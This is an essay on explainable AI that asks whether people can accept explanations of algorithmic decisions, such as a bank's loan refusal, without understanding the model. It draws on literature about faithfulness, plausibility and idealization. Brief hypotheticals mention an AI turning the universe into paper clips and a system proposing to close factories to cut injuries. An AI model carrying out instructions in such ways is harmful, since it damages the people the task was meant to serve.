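# Whether Algorithmic Explanations Can Be Accepted Without Being Understood

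## What it means to accept an explanation and what it means to understand a model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into making the outputs of computer models understandable to people. Most of it concerns models that learn from data, which banks, employers, hospitals and courts use to score, rank or classify cases. It usually produces an explanation, such as a sentence, a list of factors, or a picture with the important regions in colour. People often accept such explanations without knowing how the model works, and scholars disagree about how much that matters.

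A woman applies for a loan. The bank runs her application through a model, refuses her, and writes that her debt is too high for her income. She starts paying off her credit card. Her situation raises four different questions.

- Does she accept the statement? That is, does she treat it as good enough to stop asking and to act on?
- Does it have plausibility, meaning does it convince her?
- Does it have faithfulness, meaning does it accurately reflect what drove the model's output?
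- Does she now understand the model? Understanding here means a grasp of how the model turns inputs into outputs that lets her do things, such as predict its behaviour in a new case.

Ordinary talk of "getting an explanation" runs all of this together.

### The loan case with numbers

The four answers are easier to tell apart if the bank's model is simple enough to write down. Suppose it starts every applicant at 100 points, subtracts 2 for each percentage point by which her debt payments exceed 30% of her income, subtracts 25 for each late payment, and adds 5 for each year of the average age of her accounts. The bank lends to anyone with 80 or more. Real credit scores are fairly similar. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American scoring company FICO uses inputs including debt ratio, late payments and the age of accounts, and trains its models by logistic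 regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability.

The woman spends 45% of her income on debt, has paid late once, and has accounts that are three years old on average. Her score is 100 − 30 − 25 + 15 = 60.

The letter is faithful up to a point. Debt lowered her score more than anything else, and at 35% she would have reached 80. But the late payment would serve equally well as the reason, since without it she would have had 85. The low average age of her accounts would also serve, at a stretch, since an average of seven years would have brought her to 80. Sheh and Monteath (2018) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, much as infinitely many functions fit a single data point, and that only one of them matches the process that produced it. Here, that explanation is the whole sum, and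 the bank's letter gave her only part of it.

She finds the letter convincing, acts on it, and concludes that 45% is too much debt for this bank. Her brother also spends 45% of his income on debt and has accounts of the same age, but he has never paid late. She tells him not to apply, though he would have scored 85 and got the loan. She accepted a plausible and reasonably faithful explanation without understanding the model.

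Now suppose the bank replaces the scorecard with a neural network whose output depends mostly on her postcode, and a separate program fills in the letter with the most common reason for refusal. She gets the same sentence, finds it just as convincing and pays off the same credit card, but now the sentence is false. A former employee who received the letter and knew which postcodes the network marks down would not believe it. She might still accept it, in the sense of dropping the matter, because another lender had already approved her. And an applicant who believes every word may still keep asking if her house depends on the loan. Acceptance is a decision about when to stop asking, so it depends on the stakes and the alternatives as well as on the quality of the explanation. Answering yes or no to each question gives sixteen combinations, some of them odd but none contradictory.

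### Transparent models and opaque ones

The scorecard is transparent, meaning that a person can inspect its workings and follow them directly. Lipton separates three levels of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can take in the entire model at once and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each part makes sense on its own, as "25 points off for a late payment" does. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps the three names but uses "algorithmic transparency" for a different property, that a model's calculation from input to output is open to scrutiny.

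A simple type of model does not guarantee that people can understand it. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a weight that is easy to read can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

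An opaque model, or black box, is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. Large neural networks are opaque even to their makers, because nobody writes their rules. Developers set up a training process that adjusts the network until its outputs are good. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the resulting strategies as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers", spread over billions of computations for every word. Models are still largely opaque in 2026. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that every leading laboratory now has a team working to find out what its own AI is doing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models.

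IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, claims most individual neurons are readable after all, and that Neel Nanda of DeepMind objects. If Cammarata is right, large networks are more decomposable than most people thought. They would still be far from simulatable, since no one can step through billions of operations, however clear each one is.

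### Explanations that come afterwards

When people cannot follow the model itself, they need an explanation from another source. A post hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate process produces afterwards. One common form, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For the scorecard those numbers are −30, −25 and +15; for a neural network someone has to estimate them. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output, such as "at 35% you would have got the loan." A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but adds no information, as in "we refused your application because it did not meet our criteria." A language model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its final answer, is not post hoc in this sense because it comes first, but it is equally unclear whether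 it is faithful.

Much of the current usage of "faithfulness" and "plausibility" comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which criticizes many papers for conflating the two. Its example of the difference is a text generator that learns to explain a model's outputs by imitating human-written explanations. The generator will learn to sound right, but nothing in its training ties it to the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility is also independent of whether the model was correct, so an explanation can be persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong.

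Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when something depends on the explanation being true. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model actually reached it. An implausible explanation would have made the judge hesitate.

Jacovi and Goldberg say that the judge or the loan applicant could not tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to assess the explanation would not need it. If the bank's letter cited debts that the applicant did not have, she would know that something had gone wrong, but not whether the letter misdescribed the model or the model had somebody else's debts on file. In the second case the letter would be faithful. Sheh and Monteath reach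 a similar view from engineering. They distinguish "post-hoc rationalisation" from "introspective" explanation, which draws on the same process that produced the decision, and warn that the end user may have no way to tell which one she has received.

A more faithful explanation is not always better. A printout of every weight and activation in a neural network would be as faithful as an explanation can be, but Sheh and Monteath observe that it would be useless. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, perhaps only for certain kinds of input.

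### How to test whether someone understands

Felt understanding is a person's sense, or report, of having understood, while tested understanding is what she can show by performance. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) note in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* that explanations can leave a false impression of understanding, and asking people whether they understood cannot detect it. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, therefore propose to describe understanding by six abilities: recognising what an output refers to, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening to change them, explaining the system, and designing it. Four of these matter most in practice, and each can mislead a tester who relies on it alone.

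Prediction is the most direct test. In a forward simulation, people see new inputs and say what the model will output, as the woman in effect did for her brother. But a model with few possible outputs is easy to predict by luck. If the bank refuses nine applicants in ten, someone who always answers "refused" scores 90%. People can also learn to predict a system by watching it, without knowing how it works inside. Following the model's own steps doesn't prove understanding either. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) compares this to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives apt Chinese replies by following written rules. Similarly, a bank clerk could apply the scorecard without knowing why a late payment takes off 25 points.

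Asking people to state the rule tests something that prediction misses, but a person can repeat an explanation without understanding it, and someone who does understand may lack the words. To detect repetition without understanding, Speith and colleagues suggest asking people to reformulate the explanation or answer questions about a range of altered cases.

Spotting errors is the most important ability for someone overseeing a model, and it depends heavily on what she knew beforehand. Anyone who knows that an applicant has no debt can see that a refusal for excessive debt is wrong, even without knowing anything about the model. Conversely, a programmer who can explain the scorecard completely might be unable to judge whether 25 points is a reasonable penalty, because he has no experience of lending.

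Saying what would change the result requires reasoning backwards from the desired outcome to the inputs that would produce it. For a refused applicant, this is probably the most valuable of the four, but knowing one way to change the result is enough to pass. Lipton mentions that borrowers can improve the debt ratio in their credit score by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before. A person who knows this can change the model's output and may know nothing else about the model.

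Speith and colleagues arrange the abilities in a pyramid with designing at the top, though they allow that someone can have a higher ability without a lower one. They also hold that training a neural network is not designing it, because a designer must be able to specify how the parts work together. By that standard, even the makers of today's largest models do not fully understand them, as they themselves report.

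### Understanding an explanation, a decision and a model

"She understood" is also ambiguous about what she understood. The woman certainly understood the letter, since she knows what debt and income are. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, break the process into perceiving the explanation, comprehending its content, and interpreting it, where only interpretation connects the content to the model. A reader can perceive and comprehend an explanation very well without interpreting it. This is easy to do with a one-sentence letter in plain English, because nothing in it feels unclear.

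To understand the decision, she would also need to know why the model refused her in particular: debt took off 30 points, the late payment took off 25, and a change in either would have been enough for approval. Understanding the model takes still more, because it covers applicants who are nothing like her. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) suggests that these may be different kinds of understanding that involve different mental processes. It adds a purely functional kind, knowing which inputs go with which outputs, which may well be all that most users need. A person can know exactly why one application was refused and still be wrong about the next, and someone with a good general picture of the model may be unable to say why a particular application failed.

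Understanding also varies in depth, and Buschmeier and colleagues apply a range from shallow to deep to both "knowing that" and "knowing how". In their example, a short program prints the song "99 Bottles". A learner with shallow know-how can make the song start at 77, but fixing the line where the program prints "1 bottles" takes deep know-how. Sheh and Monteath would also ask how the model came to be as it is. For a lending model, the answer lies in its training data and can suggest where else the model will repeat a mistake.

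Few people need all of this. A refused applicant wants to know what to do next, a loan officer has to recognise when to overrule the model to avoid overreliance (following its output when it is wrong), and an auditor must find out whether the model uses postcodes as a proxy for race. Sheh and Monteath say it may be better for a household robot to give its owner an explanation she will accept than the true one, as long as it fits the behaviour she is likely to see. They require the real reasons for accident investigations and legal compliance.

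The check has to fit the purpose as well. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error. The system would therefore pass a test of users' decisions, but it would fail a test of faithfulness because every highlight would be false as an account of the model.

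In *Explaining Machines*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2023), who wants to separate explainability from the demand for transparency, asks of explanation in the digital world "what is explained, how and to whom?" She considers this a question for the social sciences as much as for engineers. Acceptance requires a slightly different version of the question. When someone accepts an explanation of a model she does not understand, who is she, what does she intend to do based on it, and what check, by her or anyone else, would reveal that the explanation was wrong?

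## Why communication theory says an explanation need not reveal the machine

The bank's letter left the woman with no idea how its model works. On one sociological view there is nothing wrong with that, because nobody who receives an explanation learns how the explainer works. Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, turns this view into an argument about algorithms, which runs roughly as follows:

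1. Communication does not carry thoughts from one party to another. Each party makes its own sense of what it hears or reads.
2. So a person who explains herself does not open her mind to anyone. She restates what she did, in terms that help the other person to go on.
3. The explanation succeeds if the other person understands enough to respond, object or elaborate.
4. People ask no more than this of each other, and have no good reason to ask more of machines.
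5. An algorithm can therefore stay opaque and still be explainable, and nobody has to make it simpler or less accurate for the purpose.

### Communication without transfer

The theory of communication here comes from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that a listener builds her own thought out of a speaker's words, using her own history and interests. None of the speaker's thought reaches her, whereas on the usual view communication succeeds only if at least part of it does. Esposito (2025), in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, uses her own article as an example. It succeeds if readers use it to produce their own thoughts, which will inevitably differ from hers.

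Luhmann divided communication into information, utterance and understanding, and *Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) applies this division to explanations of algorithms. The bank could have mentioned the woman's debt, her late payment or the age of her accounts, and it chose her debt (information). It put this into one polite sentence on paper (utterance). She then separated what the sentence told her from how the bank had worded it (understanding). She might have understood that she should pay off her credit card, or that the bank sends everybody the same letter.

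An explanation is just another communication, which people ask for when an earlier one has left them stuck. Esposito quotes Luhmann's description of explanations as "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity", meaning that they make it easier to say something next. A bare refusal gives the woman nothing to reply to. Once the bank has mentioned debt, she can object that it counted a loan she has already repaid, ask what level would be acceptable, or offer a guarantor. She can do all of this without access to anyone's mind. A loan officer who explains a refusal in person doesn't disclose her brain activity or private thoughts, and applicants don't complain.

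Esposito draws on the American sociologist C. Wright Mills for the idea that people act first and put the action into words later, if somebody asks. The process that produces the explanation is therefore separate from the one that produced the action. Post hoc explanations of algorithms have the same structure, so Esposito regards them as an imitation of ordinary communication rather than a poor substitute for transparency. She accepts that the information in them will usually differ from the information the machine used.

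Which explanation is suitable depends on who is asking. The sociologist Charles Tilly distinguished four kinds of reasons that people give each other, which Esposito adopts: conventions, stories, codes and technical accounts. A convention is a stock phrase that nobody examines, such as "you know what banks are like". A story connects events with people and their motives, as when someone explains that the woman lost her job, lived on her credit card and never caught up. A code is a rule, as when a loan officer says that the bank does not lend above a certain debt ratio. A technical account traces causes in a specialist's terms, like the sum 100 − 30 − 25 + 15, and is the only one of the four that comes close to showing how the machine works. The woman's mother would want the story and an auditor would want the sum. Each would find the other's explanation odd, though both could be true.

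### The trade-off between performance and transparency

Writers on XAI often say that the most accurate models are also the most opaque, so anyone who wants an explanation must give up some accuracy. Esposito quotes the technology writer David Weinberger, who described this trade-off as forcing AI to be "artificially stupid" enough for people to follow.

Esposito answers that the dilemma confuses transparency with explainability. Transparency is passive, since a transparent system does nothing extra, while explainability is active, because the system, or another program attached to it, must make the output understandable to a particular person. This happens after the model has finished, so it cannot make the model any worse. The bank can keep its neural network and add a program that answers questions about refusals. Esposito also thinks that revealing how the model works can hinder understanding,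 since too much detail may hide what matters. She reads a 2022 European proposal on AI liability as a move in the same direction.

A separate explainer does not affect the model's accuracy, but anyone who needs transparency still faces the trade-off between the two. The argument shows that many people who ask for an explanation want something other than transparency. It also overlooks the fact that a program that explains a neural network can be wrong about it. The bank's old scorecard avoids this problem because the scorecard is itself the explanation.

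### Partners that do not understand

Esposito argues that a program can be a partner in communication because Luhmann's theory does not require the partners to share thoughts, so it does not matter if one of them has none. She calls this "artificial communication", a term she used in a 2017 article and as the title of a 2022 book. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of machine translation. A program can translate from Chinese without knowing Chinese, and its programmers may not know it either. The program finds regularities in a huge amount of multilingual text, and readers get something informative from the result. People contribute intelligence by producing the training data, tuning the program's behaviour and giving feedback on its output. But Esposito considers the program, rather than the people whose texts it learned from, to be the users' partner, because it fits its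 answer to their request and often nobody had formulated that answer before.

She concludes that intelligence has nothing to do with the success of these systems, and that fears of an alien machine mind are groundless. This claim is much broader than her argument about explanation requires. Even if the language models of 2026 understand what they write in some sense, their users still cannot see how they operate, and Luhmann's account of explanation applies to the models as it does to people.

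She also does not think that lacking a point of view makes a machine neutral. Its results depend on its programmers' inclinations and on biases in the behaviour it learned from. A system that obeys without understanding may also carry out a request in a way the user never wanted. If asked how to reduce workplace injuries drastically, it might suggest closing the factories permanently.

### Do people know their own reasons?

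Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) defend more fully the claim that people expect too much of machines, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They favour some sort of right to an explanation, but they object to the form that official bodies had in mind. Draft recommendations from the engineers' association IEEE raised the possibility of systems that supply data "illuminating the cognitive processes" behind their conclusions. A House of Lords committee considered it unacceptable to use any AI system that substantially affects a person's life unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation. Zerilli and colleagues argue that no judge or loan officer could meet such a standard, and that applying it only to machines is a double standard.

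Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that behaviour can be explained on three levels, through physics, through design (how the parts work together), or through beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her behaviour well, and a catalogue of her brain states would not improve the explanation. They argue that decisions about bail or insurance involve the same kind of practical reasoning as Mary's, so a machine's part in them should be explained by reasons on the same level. In practice this could mean giving the weight of each main factor or a counterfactual. In one of their examples, a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if 10% or less of her driving had been at night.

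*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) offers classic evidence that people can be unaware of what influences their own choices. In one study it reports, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when he asked about it directly. A study of 378 people and four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right.

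In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example that came to mind in several categories. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across eight cues, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it. When the experimenters suggested that the word pairs had influenced them, only about a third agreed that they probably had.

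People also named causes that had made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. Their ratings of the film were no lower than anyone else's, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would, rather than by looking up the actual cause. In one experiment they cite as support, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with certain descriptive passages removed. The passages had no measurable effect on the extract's emotional impact, but students who had read them thought the passages had increased it, and students who had not read them predicted almost exactly the same increase. If people do explain themselves this way, they resemble Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator,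 which learns only to produce text that sounds right.

This evidence leaves open the possibility that people sometimes know their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected errors, although their own guesses about what would matter were no better than their subjects'. They admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a student who mentioned his mother may have been right that she mattered more than the word pair. Other psychologists soon criticised the statistics of some related studies and argued that people have some access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expect people to report correctly when the real cause is prominent and plausible, if only because people's theories about causes are then right.

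A loan officer who says she refused an applicant because of a debt of 45% of income is probably right about her reason, since that is a prominent and plausible cause. She is more likely to be wrong about her reasons when hunches play a part. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a well-groomed applicant has a better chance than an unshaven one with a human credit checker. Few credit checkers would list grooming among their reasons. So the comparison with machines works well for some human decisions and badly for others.

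Where the argument does work, it leaves open whether to hold people to a stricter standard or machines to a looser one. If the officer's account of herself is unreliable, the bank could examine her decisions more closely instead of examining the machine's less closely. Zerilli and colleagues partly take this approach. For sensitive decisions such as parole, they want periodic independent reviews of performance, whether a person or a machine decides. They would even accept stricter rules for machines that became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, to get the best performance from those machines.

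### Explanation as a joint activity

Esposito does not say how much conversation an explanation needs. A letter is a communication too, and the woman could respond to it. Keenan and Sokol, who also see explanation as a social process, ask for more than this. They complain that XAI researchers have embraced the social science finding that people like counterfactual explanations but mostly neglected the finding that people want to talk to whoever is explaining.

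A research centre at the universities of Bielefeld and Paderborn, whose opening conference Esposito introduced, starts from the idea that explainer and recipient construct an explanation together. The explainer monitors the recipient for signs that she is lost or has misunderstood. He also scaffolds her understanding, giving just enough support for the next step and withdrawing it once she can manage alone. The term "scaffolding" comes from research on how adults help children. This approach goes further than personalisation, in which a designer fits an explanation to a type of user in advance, because what the recipient needs to know may only emerge as the two talk.

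A competent loan officer would have caught the woman's mistake about her brother. If she had said she was going to tell him not to apply, the officer would have asked about his payment record, and her own late payment would have come up for the first time. The bank could not have addressed this in its letter, because she had not yet thought of her brother. She responded to the explanation by paying off her credit card, which is enough to meet Esposito's criterion, but nobody checked what she had taken from it. Keenan and Sokol mention this kind of error, in which someone wrongly extends an explanation to other outputs of the same model.

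Esposito treats the algorithm as a communication partner, but Keenan and Sokol hold that an explainer can only simulate communication, because it processes information without regard to its meaning. Its designers therefore have to anticipate what people will ask, such as "why this and not that?", and build in ways for the exchange to continue. This fairly described the explainers of 2023, which mostly offered a fixed set of responses. Today's language models can answer questions that no designer anticipated, which makes conversation much easier to provide, but what they say about a refusal may have no connection with the model that issued it.

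Keenan and Sokol also look beyond the individual user. A doctor interprets a model's prediction according to her hospital's protocols, so understanding it correctly is not enough. Organisations used to rely on qualified people to examine information and vouch for it, and an explainer has to take over part of that work. Keenan and Sokol warn that post hoc methods often cannot guarantee that their plausible explanations are correct. They also note a preference for models that are transparent by design where the stakes are high, so accepting Luhmann's theory seems compatible with wanting to look inside some machines.

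### Control with a false explanation

For Esposito, explanations are supposed to do more than keep a conversation going. They are supposed to let people control and contest what an algorithm does, and she argues that control does not require complete knowledge. For example, most drivers know very little about what happens under the bonnet, but they do know that the brake pedal slows the car, and they could not control the car if that were false.

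Consider again the bank whose neural network decides mostly by postcode while a separate program writes the letters. The woman reads that her debt is too high. She can correct a figure, ask for a target, and come back a year later with no debt. She responds, objects and elaborates, so by Esposito's criterion the explanation has succeeded at every stage. But the bank refuses her again because she still lives at the same address. All her objections were about her debt, which had little to do with the decision.

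More conversation might expose the problem, depending on where the answers come from. If she asks what would have happened at 35%, and the explainer runs the network again with that figure, she will find out that debt makes little difference. If the explainer just produces another plausible sentence, asking more questions won't expose the problem.

So she does not need access to the network's operations, but she does need an explanation that is right about what would change the output. The driver's insurance explanation can pass this test, since anyone able to run the model could enter less night driving and look at the result. This is a modest degree of faithfulness, far short of transparency, but Esposito's criterion of success does not include it. Esposito writes that explanations should let communication proceed in a "controlled, non-arbitrary way", which suggests that they must be connected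 to what the machine did, but she does not say how.

Sometimes a true explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is not enough. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, discuss the Boeing 737 Max that crashed as Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on a single sensor, which malfunctioned. On such an explanation, the system "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to push the nose down. That is correct as far as it goes, but to prevent another crash, an engineer has to know that the design allowed one faulty sensor to have such an effect.

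Esposito could reply that different people need different explanations, and that a crash investigator should get what Tilly calls a technical account. This is reasonable, but somebody has to examine how the machine works to produce one. Her thesis is only that explanation does not *necessarily* require transparency, which allows for many cases, like this one, where it does.

### What stands behind a human reason

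When a loan officer gives debt as her reason, the applicant can also rely on general knowledge about people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that machines may be as transparent as people, but argues that this doesn't matter because what remains hidden is different. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are fairly uniform, so people have a good idea of what they can lead to. A racist loan officer, for example, will discriminate in predictable ways. AI systems differ from one another in their data, goals and design, and they change fast. They may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for, and their ability to give plausible reasons can help hide it.

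Hill also cites the fear that an AI system might turn the universe into paper clips while carrying out its instructions, an outcome no human hunch would lead to. The argument works without this example, but it is an argument about degree. Hill allows that it might no longer hold if there were only one kind of opaque AI, which developed slowly and which people had observed for a long time. A bank that replaces its model every few months falls far short of these conditions.

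A person who gives a reason also commits to applying it in future decisions. Suppose the loan officer refused the woman because of her shabby coat but sincerely believes the debt was the reason. If the officer then lends to a well-dressed man with the same debt, a colleague may ask why, and she will have to change her practice or admit that she is inconsistent. She may change her practice, so an explanation that was false when she gave it can become true of her later decisions. Some philosophers think such commitments are a large part of what giving reasons is for. A program that writes letters for a neural network has no such influence on the network, which can go on sorting people by postcode however often the letters cite debt.

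The bank could itself promise to lend to anyone who meets the conditions in its letters, and regularly test the model's decisions against that promise. The reason would then be the bank's own, and the bank can be held to account for it. To the objection that machines, unlike people, cannot be held to account, Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist because human motives go astray, a problem machines do not have. But the bank does have motives, and it may send reassuring letters because they are cheaper than improving the model.

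Günther and Kasirzadeh think algorithms should by default meet a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers, because designers have more control over them and therefore more responsibility. Engineers choose how to build an algorithm and can change it afterwards, but nobody can redesign a loan officer's brain. Other considerations can override this default, for instance if the higher standard would prevent a breakthrough that only an opaque model could achieve. Zerilli and colleagues would instead let the standard depend on the stakes, whether a person or an algorithm decides. They answer the objection that one algorithm can make decisions for millions of people by pointing out that a supreme court does too. The two groups differ less over a bank's lending model than they do in theory, because both would require more than a well-phrased letter.

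Esposito concedes at the end of her article that the success of an explanation "in no way implies" that people will use the algorithm's results successfully. It means only that they can make sense of what the machine communicates, and she leaves the question of good or harmful consequences to research on responsible AI. This concession covers someone who understands an explanation and then acts badly on it, but not the woman at the second bank. She made sense of the letter and responded as any sensible person would, by spending a year paying off a debt that had hardly affected the decision.

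## Philosophical arguments about what understanding requires

The woman who spent a year paying off a debt that hardly affected the bank's decision never doubted that she knew why it had refused her. Philosophers disagree about the value of this feeling of understanding, and about whether a false account can produce real understanding. The second question matters because nearly every short explanation of an opaque model is partly false.

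### The feeling of having understood

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling that an explanation is right is no evidence that it is good, although scientists and laypeople use that feeling to decide whether to accept it. Ptolemy, for example, was sure that the earth lay at the centre of the universe, and he was wrong. People can also learn without this feeling. In experiments that Trout cites, people heard several speakers read out words over several days, and later recognised the words faster in those same voices, without being aware that they had learned anything about the voices.

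Trout attributes much of the feeling of understanding to two biases, hindsight and overconfidence. Before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. When they later asked them to recall their estimates, most remembered them as more accurate than they had been. After three to six months, 84% showed this bias. Explanations also come after the event, when the outcome seems inevitable. In a study of overconfidence, people answered questions about common causes of death and gave odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1.

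These people were much too confident, but their most confident answers were also right more often. The figures therefore don't support Trout's stronger claim that the feeling is not even positively correlated with accuracy. They also concern facts and forecasts, though Trout sees no reason to expect explanations to be different. The philosopher Henk de Regt took Trout to mean that understanding has no role in gaining knowledge. Trout calls this a misinterpretation in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*. Trout holds that the feeling is a valid cue only when the explanation is accurate, which is little use to the woman because she had no way to find out whether her explanation was accurate.

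Trout argues that scientists should ignore the feeling of understanding and check whether their theories predict well. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, thinks this may suit a scientific community with generations to work in, but not a person who has to decide something today. Nobody can investigate everything, so people need a quick signal that they have thought enough, and Nguyen proposes that a feeling of clarity is one such signal. If so, this feeling often produces acceptance directly, because it makes people stop asking questions.

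It also means that someone can engineer acceptance. Nguyen describes doing this by offering categories that are easy to apply, making scattered facts suddenly fit together, and giving people a quick explanation for anything new. A manipulator can do this better than an honest explainer, who also has to get the facts right. The manipulator's system only has to hold up until people stop examining it. Conspiracy theories are Nguyen's obvious example, but the same thing can happen without any intent to deceive. At a university where Nguyen once worked, a database passed students' test scores up a chain of "learning outcomes" until they counted as evidence that the university was achieving its core values. Staff could easily justify their courses in these terms, and so could easily forget to ask whether the scores measured a good education.

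Nguyen does not discuss explainable AI, but a feature attribution has some of the same appeal. Using the original scorecard, the bank could have told the woman that debt accounted for 55% of her lost points and the late payment for 45%. This looks more complete than a sentence about debt, but it hides the fact that fixing either problem alone would have got her the loan.

Nguyen offers the account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more evidence. Some of the supporting research is more direct, such as studies in which people were more likely to believe a statement in a more legible font. Nguyen advises people to become suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept, as many already are of food that manufacturers engineer to be delicious. But true explanations can also feel clear, so a reader who distrusts clarity will distrust them too, and will still need another way to tell which explanations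 are good.

### False accounts that give understanding

Philosophers of science have traditionally required an explanation to be true. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanations of opaque models cannot meet this requirement, and that researchers should ask instead what helps a particular audience understand. A subway map distorts distances and the position of tunnels, but it has the right lines, stations and intersections, and passengers would find a more accurate map harder to use. A simple model that approximates an opaque one can likewise be "true enough", a phrase Páez takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. It has to fit the opaque model well enough, come with sufficient information about its limits, and be understandable to its intended users.

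Like Esposito, Páez tailors the explanation to its audience, but the requirement of fit lets him say that an explanation has failed even when the audience is happy with it. He discusses a homeowner who thinks vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The homeowner does not understand the fire, because he is wrong about its cause. An engineer who explains a bridge's collapse with Newtonian physics does understand the collapse. Although the physics is strictly speaking false, its errors are far too small to matter for a bridge.

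Páez also holds that nobody can understand a single decision without some grasp of the model as a whole. Similarly, someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet cannot say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to temperatures. For Páez, even trying different inputs and watching the output is not enough, because it supports only weak generalisations. This requirement seems too strict for a refused applicant, who needs to know how a few changes to her own case would affect the decision and could learn this if the bank ran the model again. It is more reasonable for a loan officer, who has to deal with every applicant's case.

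In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends post hoc explanations against the charge that they are mere rationalisations. Critics have called them "fool's gold" that produces "ersatz understanding". Fleisher's main example is LIME, a widely used feature attribution method. To explain why an application was refused, LIME makes many altered copies of it, runs each one through the opaque model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum show which features mattered most. Because LIME calculates in a completely different way from the opaque model and sometimes gives a different answer, the critics conclude that it cannot provide much understanding.

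Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion, because scientific models have the same two defects. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules never interact. A well-known model of why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Yet both help people understand their subjects. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. Fleisher argues that good ones simplify, mark some factors as unimportant by setting them to zero, and direct attention to the pattern that people care about.

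LIME can do all of this. Suppose a similar method tried only small changes to the woman's application to the first bank. It would find that she could get the loan with less debt or without the late payment, and would treat the age of her accounts as irrelevant. Strictly speaking, the last part is false, since four more years would bring her score to 80. But she wants a loan soon and cannot make her accounts four years older, so the omission does her no harm.

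Fleisher admits that a simple model can be merely wrong, and that different methods often disagree about which features mattered. The argument removes an objection in principle, but it does not show how many of the explanations people actually receive are good idealizations. Fleisher allows that good ones may be rare at present.

### When a simplification becomes a deception

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) proposes a way to separate good idealizations from bad ones, and begins with one that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as travelling much farther. This simplification attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and was later dropped. Unlike the gas law, which omits something that barely affects a gas at low pressure and high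 temperature, the Dutch model omitted something that changed the answer to the question people were using it to settle.

Sullivan adopts a view of idealization on which a simplification is acceptable if it distorts only what makes no difference to the result. What counts as a difference depends on the purpose. The first bank's letter was good enough to guide the woman's own plans but misleading for her brother, and the second bank's letter was useless for both purposes.

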